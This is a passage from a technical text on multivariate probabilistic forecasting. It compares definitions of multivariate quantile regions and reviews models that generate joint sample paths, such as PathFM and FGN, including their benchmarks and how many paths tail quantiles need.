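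These figures assume independent days and a known, constant correlation, so a real dataset would need to be longer. Using all 45 pairs from ten series helps, but much less than having 45 times as much data, because the pairs' extremes tend to fall on the same days. Even a clear rejection does not show whether the cause is a tail-dependent copula or a changing correlation. To tell them apart, the forecaster can check whether joint exceedances become more frequent after days of high estimated correlation, a pattern that a constant copula cannot explain.

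## Forecasting multivariate quantile regions

A forecaster may need to summarise a joint forecast as a region that will contain tomorrow's outcome with 90% probability. For one series, an interval between two quantiles is such a region, but there is no agreed equivalent for several series. *Multivariate Quantiles* (Hallin and Konen, 2024) describes half a century of proposals, none of them fully accepted.

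The disagreement arises because points in a plane, unlike points on a line, have no natural order. Suppose a festival will take place tomorrow near one of two shops, North or South, with equal probability. The number of extra crates sold at the nearby shop is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10, and the other shop sells none. Are 20 extra crates at North more extreme than 12 at each shop? The first outcome has the larger maximum. The second has the larger total, but it cannot happen because only one shop sells extra crates. Every definition of a multivariate quantile depends on some way of ordering such points.

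On a plot with one shop on each axis, all the festival outcomes lie on two arms, one along each axis, with an empty gap between them. This example is simple enough to work out what each definition implies for the gap.

### Four requirements

A 90% region should contain 90% of outcomes whatever the distribution. The regions at all levels should together determine the distribution, as the quantiles of a single series do. Recording one shop's sales in bottles instead of crates should rescale the region along that shop's axis and otherwise leave it unchanged. A forecaster should be able to compute the region from a sample of realistic size.

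Hallin and Konen consider the first requirement essential. They ask what use an interquartile region would be if it held 50% of one distribution, 60% of another and 70% of a third. The second requirement is more doubtful. Serfling and Zuo (2010), in *Discussion of "Multivariate quantiles and multiple-output regression quantiles"*, argue that a quantile function is a summary and needs only the information that suits its purpose. This seems right for forecasting, since anyone with sample paths already has the whole distribution.

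### Corners

Cousin and Di Bernardino's multivariate VaR uses the joint distribution function, the probability that every series stays at or below a given corner. With stocks of $a$ extra crates at North and $b$ at South, the probability that both shops have enough is

$$1-\tfrac12\big(e^{-a/10}+e^{-b/10}\big).$$

This probability equals 0.9 with 23 crates at each shop, with 20 at North and 27 at South, and at infinitely many other corners. Each corner is a stocking plan that meets demand at both shops 90% of the time, so this definition can be used directly to decide how much to stock.

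The curve through these corners does not separate 90% of outcomes from the other 10%. On any festival day one shop sells no extra crates, so the joint distribution function at that day's outcome is below one half, and all outcomes lie below the 0.9 curve. For two independent series, 99.5% of outcomes lie below their 0.9 curve. The definition also depends on the direction of each axis, so replacing South's demand with its unsold stock gives a different curve.

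### Geometric quantiles

Chaudhuri's geometric quantiles, from 1996, extend pinball loss. For a single series, minimising pinball loss at level $\tau$ is the same as minimising the average of $|y-q|-\alpha q$ with $\alpha=2\tau-1$. Chaudhuri replaced the absolute value with the straight-line distance and gave $\alpha$ a direction $u$:

$$q(\alpha u)=\arg\min_q\; E\big[\lVert X-q\rVert-\lVert X\rVert\big]-\alpha\,u^\top q .$$

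Setting the derivative to zero gives a simpler description. From every outcome, draw an arrow of length one pointing towards $q$, and average the arrows:

$$\alpha u=E\left[\frac{q-X}{\lVert q-X\rVert}\right].$$

The arrows cancel at the centre of the data, so $\alpha$ is zero there. Far outside the data, they all point in almost the same direction, and $\alpha$ approaches one.

*Extremal behaviour and convergence rates for sample--based geometric quantiles* (2023) notes that geometric quantiles determine the distribution and move with the data when one shifts or rotates the axes. Rescaling one series does not simply rescale the quantiles, because it changes the directions from each quantile to the outcomes. A region's order also generally differs from the share of outcomes it contains. For two independent standard normal series, the region of order 0.5 contains only 32% of outcomes and the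 region of order 0.95 contains 99.6%. A forecaster who wants a 90% region can choose the order that gives one, but that order differs between distributions.

In the festival example, the impossible outcome of 15 extra crates at each shop has order 0.80, while the outcome of 20 at North and none at South has order 0.83. A point in the empty gap is therefore more central under the geometric quantile than an outcome that occurs.

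### Directional quantiles and halfspace depth

Hallin, Paindaveine and Šiman (2010), in *Multivariate quantiles and multiple-output regression quantiles*, build regions from ordinary quantile regressions. The forecaster picks a direction, treats the coordinate along it as the outcome and the remaining coordinates as regressors, and fits a quantile regression at level $\tau$. A share $\tau$ of the outcomes lies below the fitted line. The forecaster discards everything below the line and repeats this for every direction. The remaining points form the region.

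They prove that this region consists of all points with halfspace depth of at least $\tau$. The depth of a point is the smallest share of outcomes that a straight line through it can cut off. John Tukey proposed this measure, and many statisticians already used it to rank points from the centre outwards. For one series, the points with depth of at least 0.05 form the interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile.

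The equivalence helps with computation because a sample produces only finitely many distinct lines for a given $\tau$, and linear programming can find them. Hallin, Paindaveine and Šiman could compute exact regions for up to five series with a few hundred observations. Kong and Mizera (2010), in their *Discussion of "Multivariate quantiles and multiple-output regression quantiles"*, prefer an approximation for two series. They project the data onto several thousand directions and take the ordinary quantile of each projection, which is fast enough for millions of observations.

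Depth regions adapt correctly to any change of units but, like geometric regions, they need new labels, because the probability inside a region of given depth depends on the number of series. For independent standard normal series, Serfling and Zuo give the depth of a point at distance $r$ from the centre as $\Phi(-r)$, whatever the number of series. The region with depth of at least 0.05 therefore contains 90% of outcomes for one series, 74% for two and only 1% for ten. Hallin, Paindaveine and Šiman accept in *Rejoinder to "Multivariate quantiles and multiple-output regression quantiles"* (2010) that the contours need relabelling by their estimated probability content before they are read as quantile contours.

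Depth regions are also always convex, so they cannot follow the two arms of the festival example without including much of the gap between them. The region of depth 0.025 contains 90% of festival days, but it extends to about 18 extra crates at each shop. That point is still meaningful, because the combined demand there, about 37 crates, is the 97.5% quantile of total extra demand. More generally, for any weighted total of the series, no point in the region exceeds the total's 97.5% quantile.

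### Quantiles by optimal transport

The quantile function of a single series has two properties: it turns uniform draws into the right distribution, and it is increasing. Carlier and colleagues kept both properties when they defined vector quantiles in 2016. As Kan, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster*, explain, the vector quantile is a map $Q$ that turns uniform draws from a cube into the joint distribution and is the gradient of a convex function. This implies

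$$\big(Q(a)-Q(b)\big)^\top(a-b)\ge 0,$$

so moving the input in some direction never moves the output backwards along that direction. Only one map meets both conditions. It is also the cheapest way to carry the uniform distribution to the target one, if the cost is squared distance, which is why people call it an optimal transport map.

A cube has no natural family of central regions, so Hallin, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution and Quantile Functions, Ranks, and Signs in dimension d*, start from a disc, or from a ball when there are more than two series. A random point on the disc has a uniform direction and, independently, a uniform distance from the centre between 0 and 1, so half the points are within distance 0.5, although that inner disc has only a quarter of the area. The center-outward region of order 0.9 is the image of the disc of radius 0.9 under the map. If the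 outcomes have a density, this region contains exactly 90% of the outcomes by construction.

A small example shows how to compute such regions. Suppose the two shops' extra sales on nine past festival days, listed with North first and including some everyday variation at both shops, were (27, 3), (18, 6), (12, 0), (9, 3), (6, 6), (3, 9), (0, 12), (6, 18) and (3, 27). The forecaster places a regular grid of nine points on the disc: one at the centre, and four on each of two rings of radius 1/3 and 2/3, at the right, top, left and bottom.

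The next step pairs each day with one grid point so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. Since

$$\sum_i\lVert z_i-u_i\rVert^2=\sum_i\lVert z_i\rVert^2+\sum_i\lVert u_i\rVert^2-2\sum_i z_i^\top u_i$$

and the pairing affects only the last term, this means making the sum of the products $z_i^\top u_i$ as large as possible. It does not matter that the sales are much larger numbers than the grid coordinates. The best of the 362,880 pairings has a sum of 46 and puts (6, 6) at the centre:

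| | Right | Top | Left | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer ring | 27, 3 | 3, 27 | 0, 12 | 12, 0 |
| Inner ring | 18, 6 | 6, 18 | 3, 9 | 9, 3 |

Exchanging (6, 6) with (3, 9), for example, would lower the sum to 45. The forecaster then reads off the regions by radius. The centre and the inner ring outline the inner region, which holds five of the nine days. Two rings are too few for useful levels, but with a hundred rings and many directions, the region out to ring 90 holds about 90% of the sample.

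Hallin, del Barrio and colleagues could match samples of up to 20,000 points in two dimensions. They note that the computing effort depends on the number of points, not the number of series. The method's weakness is that its results depend on the units. The matching adds squared distances across series, so recording one shop in bottles and the other in crates can change which point each day is matched to. It is sensible to put all the series on a common scale first.

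The exact map for the festival example sends the half of the disc below the diagonal to North's arm and the other half to South's. This map is the gradient of $\max\{G(u_1),G(u_2)\}$, where $G$ is a convex function chosen to give the exponential distribution. The next table compares regions that each contain 90% of festival days.

| Region | Reach along each arm | Reach in the gap, at each shop |
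|---|---|---|
| Box with equal limits | 23 crates | 23 crates |
| Geometric | 23 | 19 |
| Halfspace depth | 30 | 18 |
| Center-outward | 24 | 8 |

The center-outward region includes the least space where combinations are impossible. Its order here is 0.73 rather than 0.9 because the arms have no width and therefore no density. If they had any width, the region's order would equal its probability. The definitions compare as follows on the four requirements.

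| | Holds the stated probability | Determines the distribution | Unaffected by units | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | No | Yes | Yes | Counting sample paths |
| Geometric | After relabelling | Yes | No | A convex minimisation per point |
| Halfspace depth | After relabelling | In samples | Yes | Exact for about five series |
| Center-outward | Yes | Yes | No | One matching problem |

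### A neural network as a vector quantile

Kan and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to represent forecasts with a multivariate quantile function. Their model, from 2022, starts with the encoder of DeepAR, which compresses the history of a series into a vector $h$. A second network computes a number $G(a,h)$ from that vector and a vector of random inputs $a$. Non-negative weights and suitable activation functions make $G$ convex in $a$, and the forecast is its gradient,

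$$Q(a\mid h)=\nabla_a G(a,h).$$

Each random $a$ gives one sample path, and the monotonicity condition holds whatever the network has learned. Training can minimise the energy score of the simulated paths, or it can run the map in reverse, from outcomes to normal noise, and maximise the likelihood. With the likelihood version, producing each path requires solving a small minimisation problem.

The model can forecast several series jointly, but the experiments tested it only on several time steps of one series. One competing network, MQCNN, forecasts each step's quantiles separately, so its paths treat the steps as independent. DeepAR builds its paths one step at a time. The table gives the CRPS for the sum over the whole horizon, which is affected by how well a model captures the dependence between steps.

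| Data | MQCNN | DeepAR | New model, energy score | New model, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2,324 | 3,060 | 1,724 | 2,333 |
| Road traffic | 0.419 | 0.108 | 0.095 | 0.097 |
| M4 daily | 3,090 | 3,186 | 1,752 | 1,786 |
| M4 monthly | 9,197 | 7,337 | 7,366 | 8,235 |
| M4 yearly | 3,754 | 3,749 | 3,649 | 3,784 |

The version trained on the energy score improved on the best rival by 26% for electricity and 43% for the daily series, but by only 3% for the yearly series and not at all for the monthly series. On electricity, the likelihood version did no better than treating the time steps as independent. These results, averaged over three training runs, are evidence that the model can learn dependence over time, but they don't test dependence between series.

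The paper also reports no quantile regions. Kan and colleagues acknowledge that the components of $a$ are not ordinary quantile levels, and that the quantiles of a single step can be obtained only by simulation. In practice their model generates sample paths, using an optimal transport map as its final layer.

### Vector quantile autoregression without a formula

*Nonparametric Vector Quantile Autoregression* (González-Sanz, Hallin and Yao, 2025) uses the center-outward definition to forecast regions. Unlike the linear QVAR, its method does not assume a particular equation, and it forecasts one region for all the series together.

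The estimator looks for past days that resemble today. If today's values are $x$, each past outcome $X_j$ gets a weight that depends on how close the values of the day before were to $x$:

$$w_j=\frac{K\big((X_{j-1}-x)/h\big)}{\sum_i K\big((X_{i-1}-x)/h\big)} .$$

The kernel $K$ usually decreases with distance, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly. The weighted outcomes approximate tomorrow's distribution. The forecaster then matches them to a grid of $k$ points on the disc. Because the weights are unequal, an outcome may have to divide its weight among several grid points. The matching therefore chooses amounts $\pi_{ij}\ge 0$ to minimise

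$$\sum_{i,j}\tfrac12\lVert u_i-X_j\rVert^2\,\pi_{ij},\qquad \sum_j\pi_{ij}=\frac1k,\qquad \sum_i\pi_{ij}=w_j .$$

The forecast quantile at grid point $u_i$ is the average of the outcomes matched to it, $k\sum_j\pi_{ij}X_j$. Regions again follow from the radius.

If tomorrow's outcome has a density given the past, the true quantile region of order $\tau$ contains it with probability exactly $\tau$ given that past. The coverage of the estimated region approaches $\tau$ as the record grows, but it is not guaranteed for a record of any particular length. This convergence requires a stationary series in which tomorrow's outcome depends only on a fixed number of recent days and the influence of the distant past fades quickly.

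González-Sanz and colleagues simulated three pairs of series. In the most demanding pair, tomorrow's shocks form a clover, with one cluster in the centre and three around it, and the clover slowly rotates. This rotation violates the assumption of stationarity, but the estimated contours still reproduced the clover's shape and orientation. Today's values barely helped to predict tomorrow's median but helped a great deal to predict the contours, so a point forecast would have missed nearly everything predictable. The result depended on the bandwidth, because a small one gave ragged contours and a large one blurred the clover's leaves.

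They also applied the method to brain-wave recordings from 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy people. For selected pairs of electrodes, the patients' contours were rounder than those of the healthy people, which suggests a weaker connection between the two signals. This comparison describes the groups but does not test the forecasts. The main text does not report how often later outcomes fell inside the regions or how the forecasts scored against another model's.

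### How much data the regions need

The simulated records had between 40,000 and 800,000 observations for only two series with one lag. In daily financial data, that would be 160 to 3,200 years of trading. Market and shop records cannot be that long, although electrode recordings can (the brain-wave recordings had at least 150,000 observations each).

The paper's bound on the squared error shrinks much more slowly when there are many series. With the best choice of bandwidth, it falls in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$ for two series and $T^{-1/d}$ for $d$ series when $d$ exceeds four, apart from a term that depends on how fine the grid is. Halving the rest of the bound takes 8 times as much data with two series and 1,024 times as much with ten. González-Sanz and colleagues say this is to be expected, since the method estimates both tomorrow's distribution and the transport map without assuming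 a formula for either. They also don't expect their bound to be the best possible.

With a joint model, a forecaster can construct a center-outward region without searching the past for similar days. The forecaster simulates, for example, 20,000 outcomes for tomorrow from marginal forecasts and a copula, then matches them to the grid. The accuracy of the region is limited by that of the joint forecast, and more series still require more draws. For a transport map without conditioning, the corresponding error bound is proportional to $n^{-2/d}$, where $n$ is the number of draws and $d$ the number of series, so with ten series, halving the bound takes 32 times as many draws.

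### The far tail

Regions built from a sample provide little information about outcomes more extreme than those in the sample. If 100 of 1,000 days resemble today, the boundary of a 99% region depends on roughly one outcome. González-Sanz and colleagues drew contours at orders 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so their experiments do not test tail regions.

Halfspace depth has a similar limit, as Serfling and Zuo point out, because an extreme outlier and an ordinary point on the edge of the data can both have depth $1/n$. Hallin, Paindaveine and Šiman reply that their quantile regressions also produce a second number, which grows with the distance between the average outcome above the fitted line and the average outcome below it. When they moved one point steadily away from 98 others, the line stayed where it was, but the outlier could be detected from this number. They relate it to CVaR, which also depends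 on the size of extreme losses.

Geometric quantiles extend beyond the sample, but their extremes mostly reflect the covariance matrix. To see why, place $q$ at a large distance $r$ from the centre, in direction $u$. An outcome at distance $s$ to the side of that direction has an arrow that deviates by an angle of about $s/r$, which shortens its contribution along $u$ by about $s^2/2r^2$. Averaging over outcomes gives

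$$1-\alpha\approx\frac{V_\perp}{2r^2},\qquad r\approx\sqrt{\frac{V_\perp}{2(1-\alpha)}},$$

where $V_\perp$ is the variance at right angles to $u$. A normal and a heavy-tailed distribution with the same covariance matrix therefore have nearly the same extreme geometric quantiles. The contours can even have the wrong shape. For two independent normal series with standard deviations of 3 and 1, the contour of order 0.999 reaches 23 along the wide axis and 67 along the narrow one.

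Singha, Kratz and Vadlamani (2026), in *Extreme Geometric Quantiles Under Minimal Assumptions, with a Connection to Tukey Depth*, acknowledge the problem and suggest using higher-order terms to tell such distributions apart. They also derive bounds that don't require a finite variance or mean. One guarantees that the geometric region of order $\alpha$ contains every point with halfspace depth of at least $(1-\alpha^2)/M$. For distributions that look the same in every direction, $M$ can be as large as 0.084 with two series but only about 0.009 with ten. At order 0.999, the guarantee therefore covers depths down to 0.024 with two series and about 0.2 with ten. Even for two standard normal series the bound is loose, guaranteeing a radius of 2.0 when the true radius is 22.

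### Whether anyone needs a region

Kong and Mizera reject the search for a multivariate quantile, arguing that multivariate data may not need one because ordinary quantiles of well-chosen combinations of the variables answer real questions. Their example is body mass index, whose logarithm is log weight minus twice log height. A health professional understands its 75% quantile. Directional quantile regression instead gives the 75% quantile of body mass index given another combination of weight and height, and Kong and Mizera doubt that anyone could explain what that means. Hallin, Paindaveine and Šiman answer that practitioners use quantile regression every day and have no trouble understanding a line that minimizes weighted absolute deviations.

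For most decisions in this field, Kong and Mizera seem to be right. The manager of the shared warehouse needs a quantile of total demand, a combination chosen in advance, and no region improves on that quantile. A region can even mislead, because it treats deviations in every direction as equally bad. Half of the festival days outside the 90% depth region have more than 30 extra crates, but the other half have less than one, which costs the shops nothing. In the nine-day sample, the day with 12 extra crates at North and none at South is on the outer ring, while the day with 18 at North and 6 at South is on the inner one.

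González-Sanz and colleagues name multivariate VaR and expected shortfall as obvious applications of their regions, but they do not say how a bank would turn a region into an amount of capital. Monitoring is a stronger application, because any unusual combination of values matters and nobody knows in advance which one to look for. A hospital that monitors several electrodes could raise an alarm whenever the readings fall outside a 99% region. Anyone who uses a region this way should check how often outcomes fall outside it and in which directions, because a region with correct overall coverage can still exclude too many outcomes on one side.

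## Generating joint future paths with a single model

A forecaster can train one network to generate joint sample paths instead of joining separate forecasts with a copula. The network takes the history and a set of random numbers and returns one path covering every series and every step. New random numbers give another path, and the forecaster can estimate quantiles of a total, a maximum or a single series from many such paths. The network has to learn the dependence from data, and most training losses and benchmarks are only weakly sensitive to errors in that dependence.

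### From low-rank copulas to diffusion

The first large models of this kind still used a Gaussian copula. *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes* (Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues, 2019) paired one with a recurrent network, which reads a series step by step and keeps a running summary. Two thousand series have about two million pairwise correlations. To avoid estimating each one, the model gives every series its own noise variance and a sensitivity to each of ten common factors. That takes 22,000 numbers, which the network recomputes at every step, so the correlations can change during the day. Across six datasets, the next best CRPS was on average 40% higher for the sum of all series, but only 10% higher for single series. But the model is poorly suited to extreme quantiles, because it estimates each marginal distribution from the last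 100 values and cuts off levels below about 0.02 and above about 0.98.

*TACTiS* (Drouin, Marcotte and Chapados, 2022) uses a transformer to learn the copula. The model draws a quantile level for the first variable, then one for the second given the first, and so on, each from a histogram whose heights the network sets. Training has to cover random orderings of the variables, and ten variables already have 3.6 million orderings. *TACTiS-2* (Ashok, Marcotte and colleagues, 2023) proved that a precaution of this kind is necessary. If flexible marginals and a flexible copula are fitted together without constraints, an error in the marginals can cancel an opposite error in the copula, which leaves the joint distribution right but the marginal quantiles wrong. The paper's simpler solution is to fit the marginals first, freeze them, and then fit the copula.

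Diffusion models do not need a copula. Rasul, Seward and colleagues (2021) introduced TimeGrad in *Autoregressive Denoising Diffusion Models for Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*. It turns noise into values for all series at the next time step, then uses those values to generate the following step. According to *Effective Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Fourier Adaptive Noise-Separated Diffusion* (2025), errors accumulate when TimeGrad forecasts far ahead, whereas CSDI generates the whole forecast window at once.

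Dependence between series and dependence over time are separate problems for all these models. Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors*, point out that most multivariate networks assume errors at successive steps are independent given the past. In hourly data, they found that errors were clearly correlated from one hour to the next for a model like the one by Salinas and colleagues. A model can therefore correctly describe how series move together within an hour and still get the quantile of a daily total wrong.

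### How PathFM turns noise into a path

*PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a time series foundation model that uses flow matching to generate paths for several series at once. The model comes in two sizes, 126 million and 300 million parameters.

Before training, they centre and scale each series using its own history, then compress large values with the inverse hyperbolic sine. For each training example, let $Y$ be the actual future, a table with one row per step and one column per series. They draw a table of noise $Z$ of the same shape, in which every entry is an independent normal number with standard deviation 0.75, and blend the two:

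$$X_t=(1-t)\,Z+t\,Y,\qquad 0\le t\le 1 .$$

The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the history, and predicts $Y-Z$, the direction from the noise to the future. Many combinations of noise and future give the same blend, so the best prediction is an average over them. Substituting for $Z$ gives

$$v(x,t)=\frac{E[Y\mid X_t=x]-x}{1-t} .$$

To forecast, one draws fresh noise and moves it along the velocity field from $t=0$ to $t=1$, where it becomes a joint future path.

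If the two series are always both +1 or both −1, and we ignore the scaling, the expected future given any blend $x$ with $t$ above zero is the same for both series and has the same sign as $x_1+x_2$. Noise of (0.9, −0.4) has a positive sum, so it ends at (1, 1), while (−0.9, 0.4) ends at (−1, −1). The two noise values are independent, but the two series always end at the same value because the velocity of each depends on the current values of both.

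Following the velocity accurately takes several small steps, and the network must run once for each. A single large step fails because the blend at $t=0$ is pure noise and contains no information about the future. The velocity there is $E[Y]-x$, so one full step moves every noise draw $x$ to the mean forecast $E[Y]$. In the example, every path would put both series at zero, an outcome that never occurs.

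Distillation removes most of this computation. Yao and colleagues train a second network, the student, to output the velocities for 20 small intervals in one run. The original network stays frozen and supplies the correct velocity at points the student reaches. On the path benchmark described below, an experiment with the smaller model gave a score of 0.522 for the student with one run, compared with 0.508 for the original with ten. The finished model generates 32 paths in 52 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. Chronos-2 takes 23 milliseconds to produce quantiles and turn them into paths without any dependence.

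The last stage of training improves the marginals. The student generates eight paths, and Yao and colleagues adjust it to lower the CRPS of each series at each step. They average the distances over the 56 pairs of different draws, because including each draw's zero distance from itself would understate the spread and push the model towards forecasts that are too narrow. CRPS does not measure dependence, so they also retain the distillation loss, which keeps the student close to the jointly trained original. Adding the energy score to this stage changed the benchmark result by only 0.00002, and adding the CRPS of the mean and maximum made it slightly worse.

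### Ninety-four tasks scored over time

Yao and colleagues compared models on 94 tasks from fev-bench with six scores: the energy score of the path, the energy score of its step-to-step changes, the variogram score between time steps, and the CRPS of the total, of the maximum and of the time when the series first crosses a threshold. They compute each score for one series at a time and then average over series, so the benchmark tests dependence over time but not between series. A result of zero means that a model's losses equal those of a forecast that repeats the last season, and a result of 0.55 means that they are 55% lower.

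Models that output quantiles need a coupling to generate joint paths. The best coupling tested was the historical coupling of Baron and colleagues, which uses the correlation between successive past values and adds exponential tails. The table compares the larger PathFM with Google's TimesFM-3 using this coupling, with 32 paths for each model.

| Score (higher is better) | PathFM | TimesFM-3, historical coupling |
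|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.4995 | 0.5061 |
| Energy score of changes | 0.4595 | 0.4574 |
| Variogram score over time | 0.6305 | 0.6171 |
| Total | 0.5476 | 0.5586 |
| Maximum | 0.5234 | 0.4860 |
| First crossing | 0.5924 | 0.6171 |
| All six | 0.5458 | 0.5446 |

The overall difference is not significant, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.013. TimesFM-3 has the better marginal forecasts, which help it on every row, and its loss for totals is 2% lower. PathFM's clearest advantage is for the maximum, where its loss is 7% lower. TimesFM-3 with independent steps scores only 0.492, so the coupling matters far more than the choice between these two models. A version that takes the correlation from residuals scored 0.530, below the simpler version that uses raw values, although in theory the correlation should come from forecast errors.

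A historical coupling needs enough history. When both models could see only the last 64 steps, PathFM scored 0.434 and TimesFM-3 scored 0.403, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. When they could see up to 8,192 steps, the interval included zero.

These comparisons reflect both the quality of the marginals and the quality of the dependence. To separate the two, Yao and colleagues took 128 PathFM paths per forecast and regrouped the simulated values into different paths without changing the values themselves, much as Choi and colleagues did with quantile models.

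| How the values form paths | Result on the six scores |
|---|---|
| PathFM's own pairing | 0.5524 |
| Historical coupling | 0.5321 |
| Independent | 0.4668 |

PathFM's own pairing beat the historical coupling by 0.020 (interval 0.015 to 0.027). This is good evidence that the network learned something about dependence over time that one correlation per series does not capture. But that single correlation achieves three quarters of the improvement over independence.

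### Weaker evidence across series

Yao and colleagues used the variogram score, where lower is better, to evaluate how well forecasts capture dependence between series. They computed it between pairs of series at the same time step, on 35 tasks with several series.

| Forecast | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PathFM, larger model | 0.1407 | 0.1005 to 0.1907 |
| TimesFM-3, historical coupling | 0.1415 | 0.1009 to 0.1927 |
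| TimesFM-3, independent | 0.1452 | 0.1045 to 0.1965 |
| Chronos-2, historical coupling | 0.1461 | 0.1034 to 0.1990 |
| Chronos-2, independent | 0.1496 | 0.1072 to 0.2020 |

Here the historical coupling includes correlations between series. The intervals are wide mainly because the tasks differ so much, so comparisons within each task are more informative. In those comparisons, PathFM was significantly better than both independent versions and the coupled Chronos-2, but not significantly better than the coupled TimesFM-3. The gap between PathFM and the independent TimesFM-3 is only 3%, which may understate the role of dependence, since even a perfect forecast would not score zero. But the models also have different marginals, and Yao and colleagues scored the re-paired paths only over time. The results therefore don't show that PathFM's learned links between series work better than a simple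 copula.

Yao and colleagues trained separate versions of PathFM for a second test, which used 135 chaotic systems whose coordinates move together according to fixed equations. They ran each model for 4,096 steps and compared the distribution of weighted sums of the coordinates with the true long-run distribution. The average distance was 0.25 for PathFM, 0.41 for the older Chronos, which also samples paths, and 0.05 for real trajectories. PathFM preserved the joint behaviour best but was still far from the true distribution. The test measures where a system spends its time in the long run, which is easier to learn than the joint distribution of the next values given the current ones.

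### A weather model that trains only on marginals

In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) obtained realistic joint forecasts with a loss that ignores dependence. Their model, FGN, forecasts 84 weather variables at about a million grid points, or 87 million numbers per step. During training it produces two forecasts from the same starting weather, and the loss is a weighted average of the CRPS at every point. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) notes that any model with the right marginals minimises such a loss, including one that treats all points as independent.

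The weather model FGN cannot generate values at different locations independently because each of its networks uses only 32 random numbers per step. Each network feeds the same 32 numbers into every layer and applies the same weights at every location, so each number affects the whole map. For example, one number might shift a storm's path, which would change the wind consistently at thousands of points.

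Sharing random numbers between the two shops can help a network learn how their sales are related, but doesn't guarantee it. If each shop has its own random number, the network can get both marginals right and leave the shops independent. If one random number drives both shops smoothly, their sales have to be linked, but they could always rise together or always move in opposite directions, and CRPS is the same in both cases. Alet and colleagues speculate that, with millions of marginals to fit and so few random numbers, modelling the true dependence is the easiest solution for the network. That seems plausible for weather, where neighbouring points have similar inputs and obey the same physics, but less so for ten unrelated products or ten stocks from different industries.

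The benchmark was GenCast, an earlier diffusion model trained on the joint distribution. FGN's CRPS was 6.5% lower on average at single points, 8.7% lower for regional averages and 7.5% lower for regional maxima. It was 4.8% lower for wind speed, which combines two forecast variables. The single-point result measures only the marginals, while the other three also reflect dependence between places or variables at the same time. Better marginals explain part of these gains, but a model that got the spatial dependence badly wrong could hardly have done so well on regional averages. Dependence over time comes from feeding each step's output back into the model.

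Feeding a model's outputs back in during training also gives it indirect information about dependence, because a wrong joint pattern in the first step is likely to make the marginals wrong in later steps. FGN could learn about dependence this way, since the final stage of its training scores up to eight consecutive steps. Alet and colleagues therefore tested a smaller version trained only on single steps. It still generally outperformed GenCast, including on the regional scores.

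FGN's maps sometimes show faint honeycomb patterns, and Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few. Other weather models use many more. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) describes AIFS-ENS, which is also trained on a form of CRPS but adds separate noise at each of 40,320 points inside the network. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) removes the restriction on noise and adds a CRPS penalty on the map's spatial frequencies, which depend on many points at once. In *STIPP*, Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues (2026) forecast hourly weather at 122 stations in the French Alps and train on the energy score of each station's 42-hour series. This loss rewards the right dependence over time, but for dependence between stations they rely on a small shared noise vector, as FGN does.

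Training a model on the joint distribution does not guarantee that it captures the dependence between series either. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea level jointly at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. At every horizon from 2 to 12 weeks, the model had a better CRPS than random draws from past years but a worse variogram score. The largest failure was for Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. If two stations with that correlation have equal variances, the difference between their levels has a fifth of the standard deviation of either level, so an error too small to matter for either station can still be large for the difference.

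Howard and Barnes also simulated a simplified atmosphere and found that training on up to 170 years of data did not eliminate the difference between marginal and joint skill. A simulation based on the true equations had almost no such difference, so Howard and Barnes attribute it to learned models in general. But they made that comparison only at the shortest horizon, and FGN's results are evidence against such a broad conclusion. Their diagnostic is useful whatever the cause. They shuffle the simulated values of each series separately, which destroys the dependence but leaves the marginals unchanged, and then recompute the variogram score. If the score barely changes, the model has learned little about how the series move together.

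### How many paths a tail quantile needs

Estimating a quantile from sample paths adds a sampling error. For independent paths, this error follows the same formula as for a quantile estimated from past data, with the number of paths $N$ in place of the number of observations. Suppose total demand at the two shops is normal with a mean of 100 crates and a standard deviation of 20. The density at the 99% quantile is then $0.0267/20$, and the standard error is $75/\sqrt N$ crates. To be within 2 crates of the model's own quantile 95% of the time, the forecaster needs about 5,400 paths, found by solving $1.96\times75/\sqrt N=2$. The table repeats the calculation for other levels and for a Student-t total with 3 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation.

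| Quantile of the total | Paths needed, normal | Paths needed, Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,700 | 3,000 |
| 99% | 5,400 | 36,000 |
| 99.9% | 34,000 | 1.6 million |

Halving the permitted error to 1 crate multiplies each number by four. The 32 paths in the PathFM benchmark are far too few for this purpose. If they are independent, there is a 72% chance that none of them exceeds the model's 99% quantile.

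PathFM reduces the sampling error by spreading its noise evenly. With 32 paths, it divides the normal distribution into 32 equally likely parts and uses the midpoint of each part once for every series and step. On marginal scores, 32 such paths are about as accurate as 256 independent ones. But no single noise value then lies beyond the 98.4% level, so a small set of these paths also estimates the far tail poorly. PathFM can generate more paths quickly, producing 512 in about 0.2 seconds when it forecasts 16 histories at once. At that speed, 5,400 paths would take about 2 seconds and 36,000 about 15.

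Sampling more paths brings the estimate closer to the model's quantile, which may differ from the true quantile. With 512 independent paths, the larger PathFM's 90% intervals contained only 86.5% of outcomes across 100 tasks, so misses were about a third more frequent than they should have been. Going from 32 to 1,024 paths raised the coverage of 80% intervals by four percentage points, but the gains shrank as the number of paths grew, so most of the remaining gap comes from error in the model.

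For a normal distribution, coverage of 86.5% means that the forecast is about 9% too narrow, and outcomes would exceed its 99% quantile 1.7% of the time. If the forecast of total demand is also 9% too narrow, the model's 99% quantile is 142.3 crates, while the true one is 146.5. The typical error of the estimate, combining the model's error and sampling error, is then 4.8 crates with 1,000 paths, 4.3 with 10,000, and still 4.2 with a million.

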